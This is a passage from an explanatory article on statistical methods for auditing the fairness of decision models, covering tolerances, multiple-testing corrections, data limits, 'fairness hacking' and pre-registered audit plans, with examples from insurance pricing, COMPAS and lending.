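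The study set two tolerances. One, from the four-fifths rule, required a price ratio within 0.80, which lets one group pay up to 25% more. The other, from a draft Colorado regulation, capped the gap at 5% of the average premium, or about $18.50. An insurer had to meet both, and all 34 failed. Applying each tolerance separately to the study's published confidence intervals gives very different results:

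| Tolerance | Pass | Fail | Too uncertain to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price ratio within 0.80 | 17 | 9 | 8 |
| Gap within 5% of the average premium | 0 | 34 | 0 |

For half of the insurers, the result depends on which of these two numbers is used. Huang and Hooker took both from existing rules and say it would be better to base the number on how much the gaps harm consumers. The parties to a loan audit could do this by estimating how many creditworthy applicants a five-point gap would leave without a loan.

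### False alarms

Suppose a model meets five criteria exactly, and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23

If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive and the tests are independent, repeating the five tests for each of 14 groups would raise the chance of at least one false positive to 97%. Tests that use the same decisions are seldom independent, but for five tests the chance can still be as high as 25%.

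The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) recommends considering it for audits. With five tests, each at the 1% level, the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, but the auditor will miss more real violations.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported violations, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The auditor sorts the p-values (the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the model met the criterion) from smallest to largest and compares them in order with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The auditor then finds the last p-value below its limit and reports that violation and all those before it. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60, the auditor would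 report three violations under this procedure and one under Bonferroni.

These corrections suit an audit that treats a model as fair until the data show otherwise. Huang and Hooker reverse the burden of proof. An insurer passes only if the whole confidence interval for its gap lies within the tolerance, fails if the whole interval lies outside, and otherwise gets a verdict of "insufficient information". Under this rule, extra criteria do not make a wrongful pass more likely, because a model that violates one criterion would still have to pass that test by luck. They do make it harder for a fair model to pass. If a fair model has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five. Collecting more data is the main way to raise that chance.

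Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, shows that fixed thresholds such as the four-fifths rule raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. Ferrara uses different tests for large and small groups and calculates the smallest gap that the data could reveal for each group. If an auditor publishes that figure, readers can see when a group passed only because it was too small for the test to detect a disparity.

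### Certifying a violation and screening for one

An auditor whose report could lead to a fine should be slow to declare a violation, while one looking for early signs of trouble should worry more about missing one. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) offer separate tests for these two purposes in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*. All of them ask whether a gap exceeds a tolerance fixed in advance. The certifying test declares a violation only if the data would be surprising even if the true gap were exactly at the tolerance. The screening tests accept more false alarms to catch more violations.

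In one simulation, the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to test 26 groups of about 38 people each. When every group's gap exactly equaled the tolerance, the certifying test wrongly flagged at least one group in 5% of audits, and the most sensitive screening test did so in 90%. When every group was moderately over the tolerance, the certifying test detected 12% of the violations and the screening test detected 46%.

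The distinction is sound, but auditors may not need a new test to apply it. By the paper's formulas, in large samples the most sensitive screening test works like an ordinary one-sided test at the 8% level combined with a 5% chance of raising an alert at random. Compared with that screening test, an ordinary test at about the 12.6% level would raise as many false alarms for gaps at the tolerance and fewer for smaller gaps. It would also catch more violations.

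Tang and colleagues also applied their tests to COMPAS. They found with 90% confidence that the PPV was at least 2.5 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. The tool therefore violates predictive parity with a tolerance of one point. The certifying test detects no violation with a tolerance of three points, but this is not evidence that COMPAS complies. ProPublica's counts put the gap at about four points, so an auditor who required proof of compliance within three points could not have passed the tool.

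### What the available data allow

An auditor without repayment records can test demographic parity but not equalized odds or predictive parity, whatever the parties prefer. A lender that refuses to share those records has in effect chosen the criterion, and the auditor should say so in the report.

Even demographic parity requires data on the population the model is used for. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which Californians earned over $50,000. The true gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions was one percentage point. When they audited the model with data on people from other states, their estimate of the gap was off by 13 points on average.

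Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, studied how much data an auditor needs. They simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending in Georgia and the other public health coverage in New York, and degraded the data in ways that auditors often encounter:

- **Small samples.** The reoffending model labelled Black people as future reoffenders 7 points more often than white people. With 1,000 records, more than 10% of samples pointed to a gap in the opposite direction, and with 500 records, 25% did.
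- **Missing inputs.** If the auditor ran the model without one of its important inputs, large disparities looked smaller than they were.
- **Synthetic data.** Artificial records that imitated the real ones hid disparities so often that the researchers advise against using them.
- **Counts with added noise.** Tables of correct and incorrect decisions for each group, slightly altered to protect privacy, gave reliable results with more than about 5,000 people.

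The last finding is encouraging for an auditor who wants to test several criteria, because one such table per group is enough to calculate demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined a childcare benefit fraud model using only tables of this kind. But Zaccour and colleagues gave their simulated auditors everyone's true outcome. A lender couldn't complete the table, because it doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

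Garcia Bourrée and colleagues are more hopeful about synthetic data. In two versions of their method, the company generates artificial records designed to preserve the relationships between group, outcome and decision. These records should work for testing the standard criteria, but the auditor has to name the criteria before the company generates the data. If a borrowers' group later asks to compare only applicants with similar savings, the records may not preserve how savings relate to the other variables.

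### Choosing the measure after seeing the results

Testing many criteria also gives a company more results to choose from. Meding and Hagendorff call choosing a favorable one "fairness hacking", after p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. A company can change the groups it compares or the measure it uses until it gets the answer it wants. A critic can do the same to make a fair model look unfair.

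They simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no characteristics to show how easily chance produces such results. At the 5% level, about 50 characteristics should show a significant gap, even though none is related to the model. They also demonstrated both kinds of hacking on real data, including an American health survey with 134 yes-or-no characteristics.

A company can also make its model look fair by moving the cut-off and reporting only one type of error. In Alsayed's face recognition study, raising the cut-off shrank the gap in false positive rates almost to zero while the gap in false negative rates grew.

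These examples show that companies could do this, but not how often they do. Meding and Hagendorff are careful not to accuse either side in the COMPAS dispute of doing this. They consider the Bonferroni correction and similar methods useful against switching groups, but think that defences against switching measures are still at an early stage of development.

### Fixing the choices in advance

One defence they borrow from science is to register a study's plan with a neutral party before starting it. Huang and Hooker's protocol for insurance audits shows what such a plan could contain. Before examining the data, the auditor chooses and documents:

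- the fairness criterion
- the protected characteristic, and how to infer it if the company does not record it
- the factors that may legitimately explain a price difference
- the outcome to compare, such as a quoted premium or an approval
- the tolerances and the significance level
- the formula for statistical uncertainty
- which companies and variables to test, and whether to correct for several tests
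- the sample of customer profiles.

The choice of formula changed the result in Illinois. The researchers also tested whether local risk served as a stand-in for race, by checking how much its estimated effect on price changed when they added race to the calculation. The usual formula treats the two estimates as independent, although both use the same prices, and it flagged none of the 34 insurers. With the corrected formula, the change was significant for all 34 and large enough to count as a violation for 16. Those 16 could have passed this test if they had been allowed to choose the formula afterwards.

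The results also depended on the criterion. All 34 insurers failed the price comparison, but 18 passed the test for stand-ins. Under the protocol, the auditor must match the criterion to the purpose of the audit and the relevant law. The protocol has no rule for who decides if an insurer and its customers disagree about the purpose. The study also could not show that choosing a criterion in advance changes behaviour, because it used data from 2017 in which ProPublica had already reported higher premiums for minority neighbourhoods.

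Registration also comes too late if the company already knows how its model performs. A lender that has privately tested ten criteria can propose the one it passes, and the registered plan will look proper. The auditor can reduce this risk by asking the company to disclose its earlier tests before anyone proposes a criterion, and by letting the other parties propose first. A company could also commission several audits and publish only the most favorable one, unless the neutral party keeps a public list of every audit that begins.
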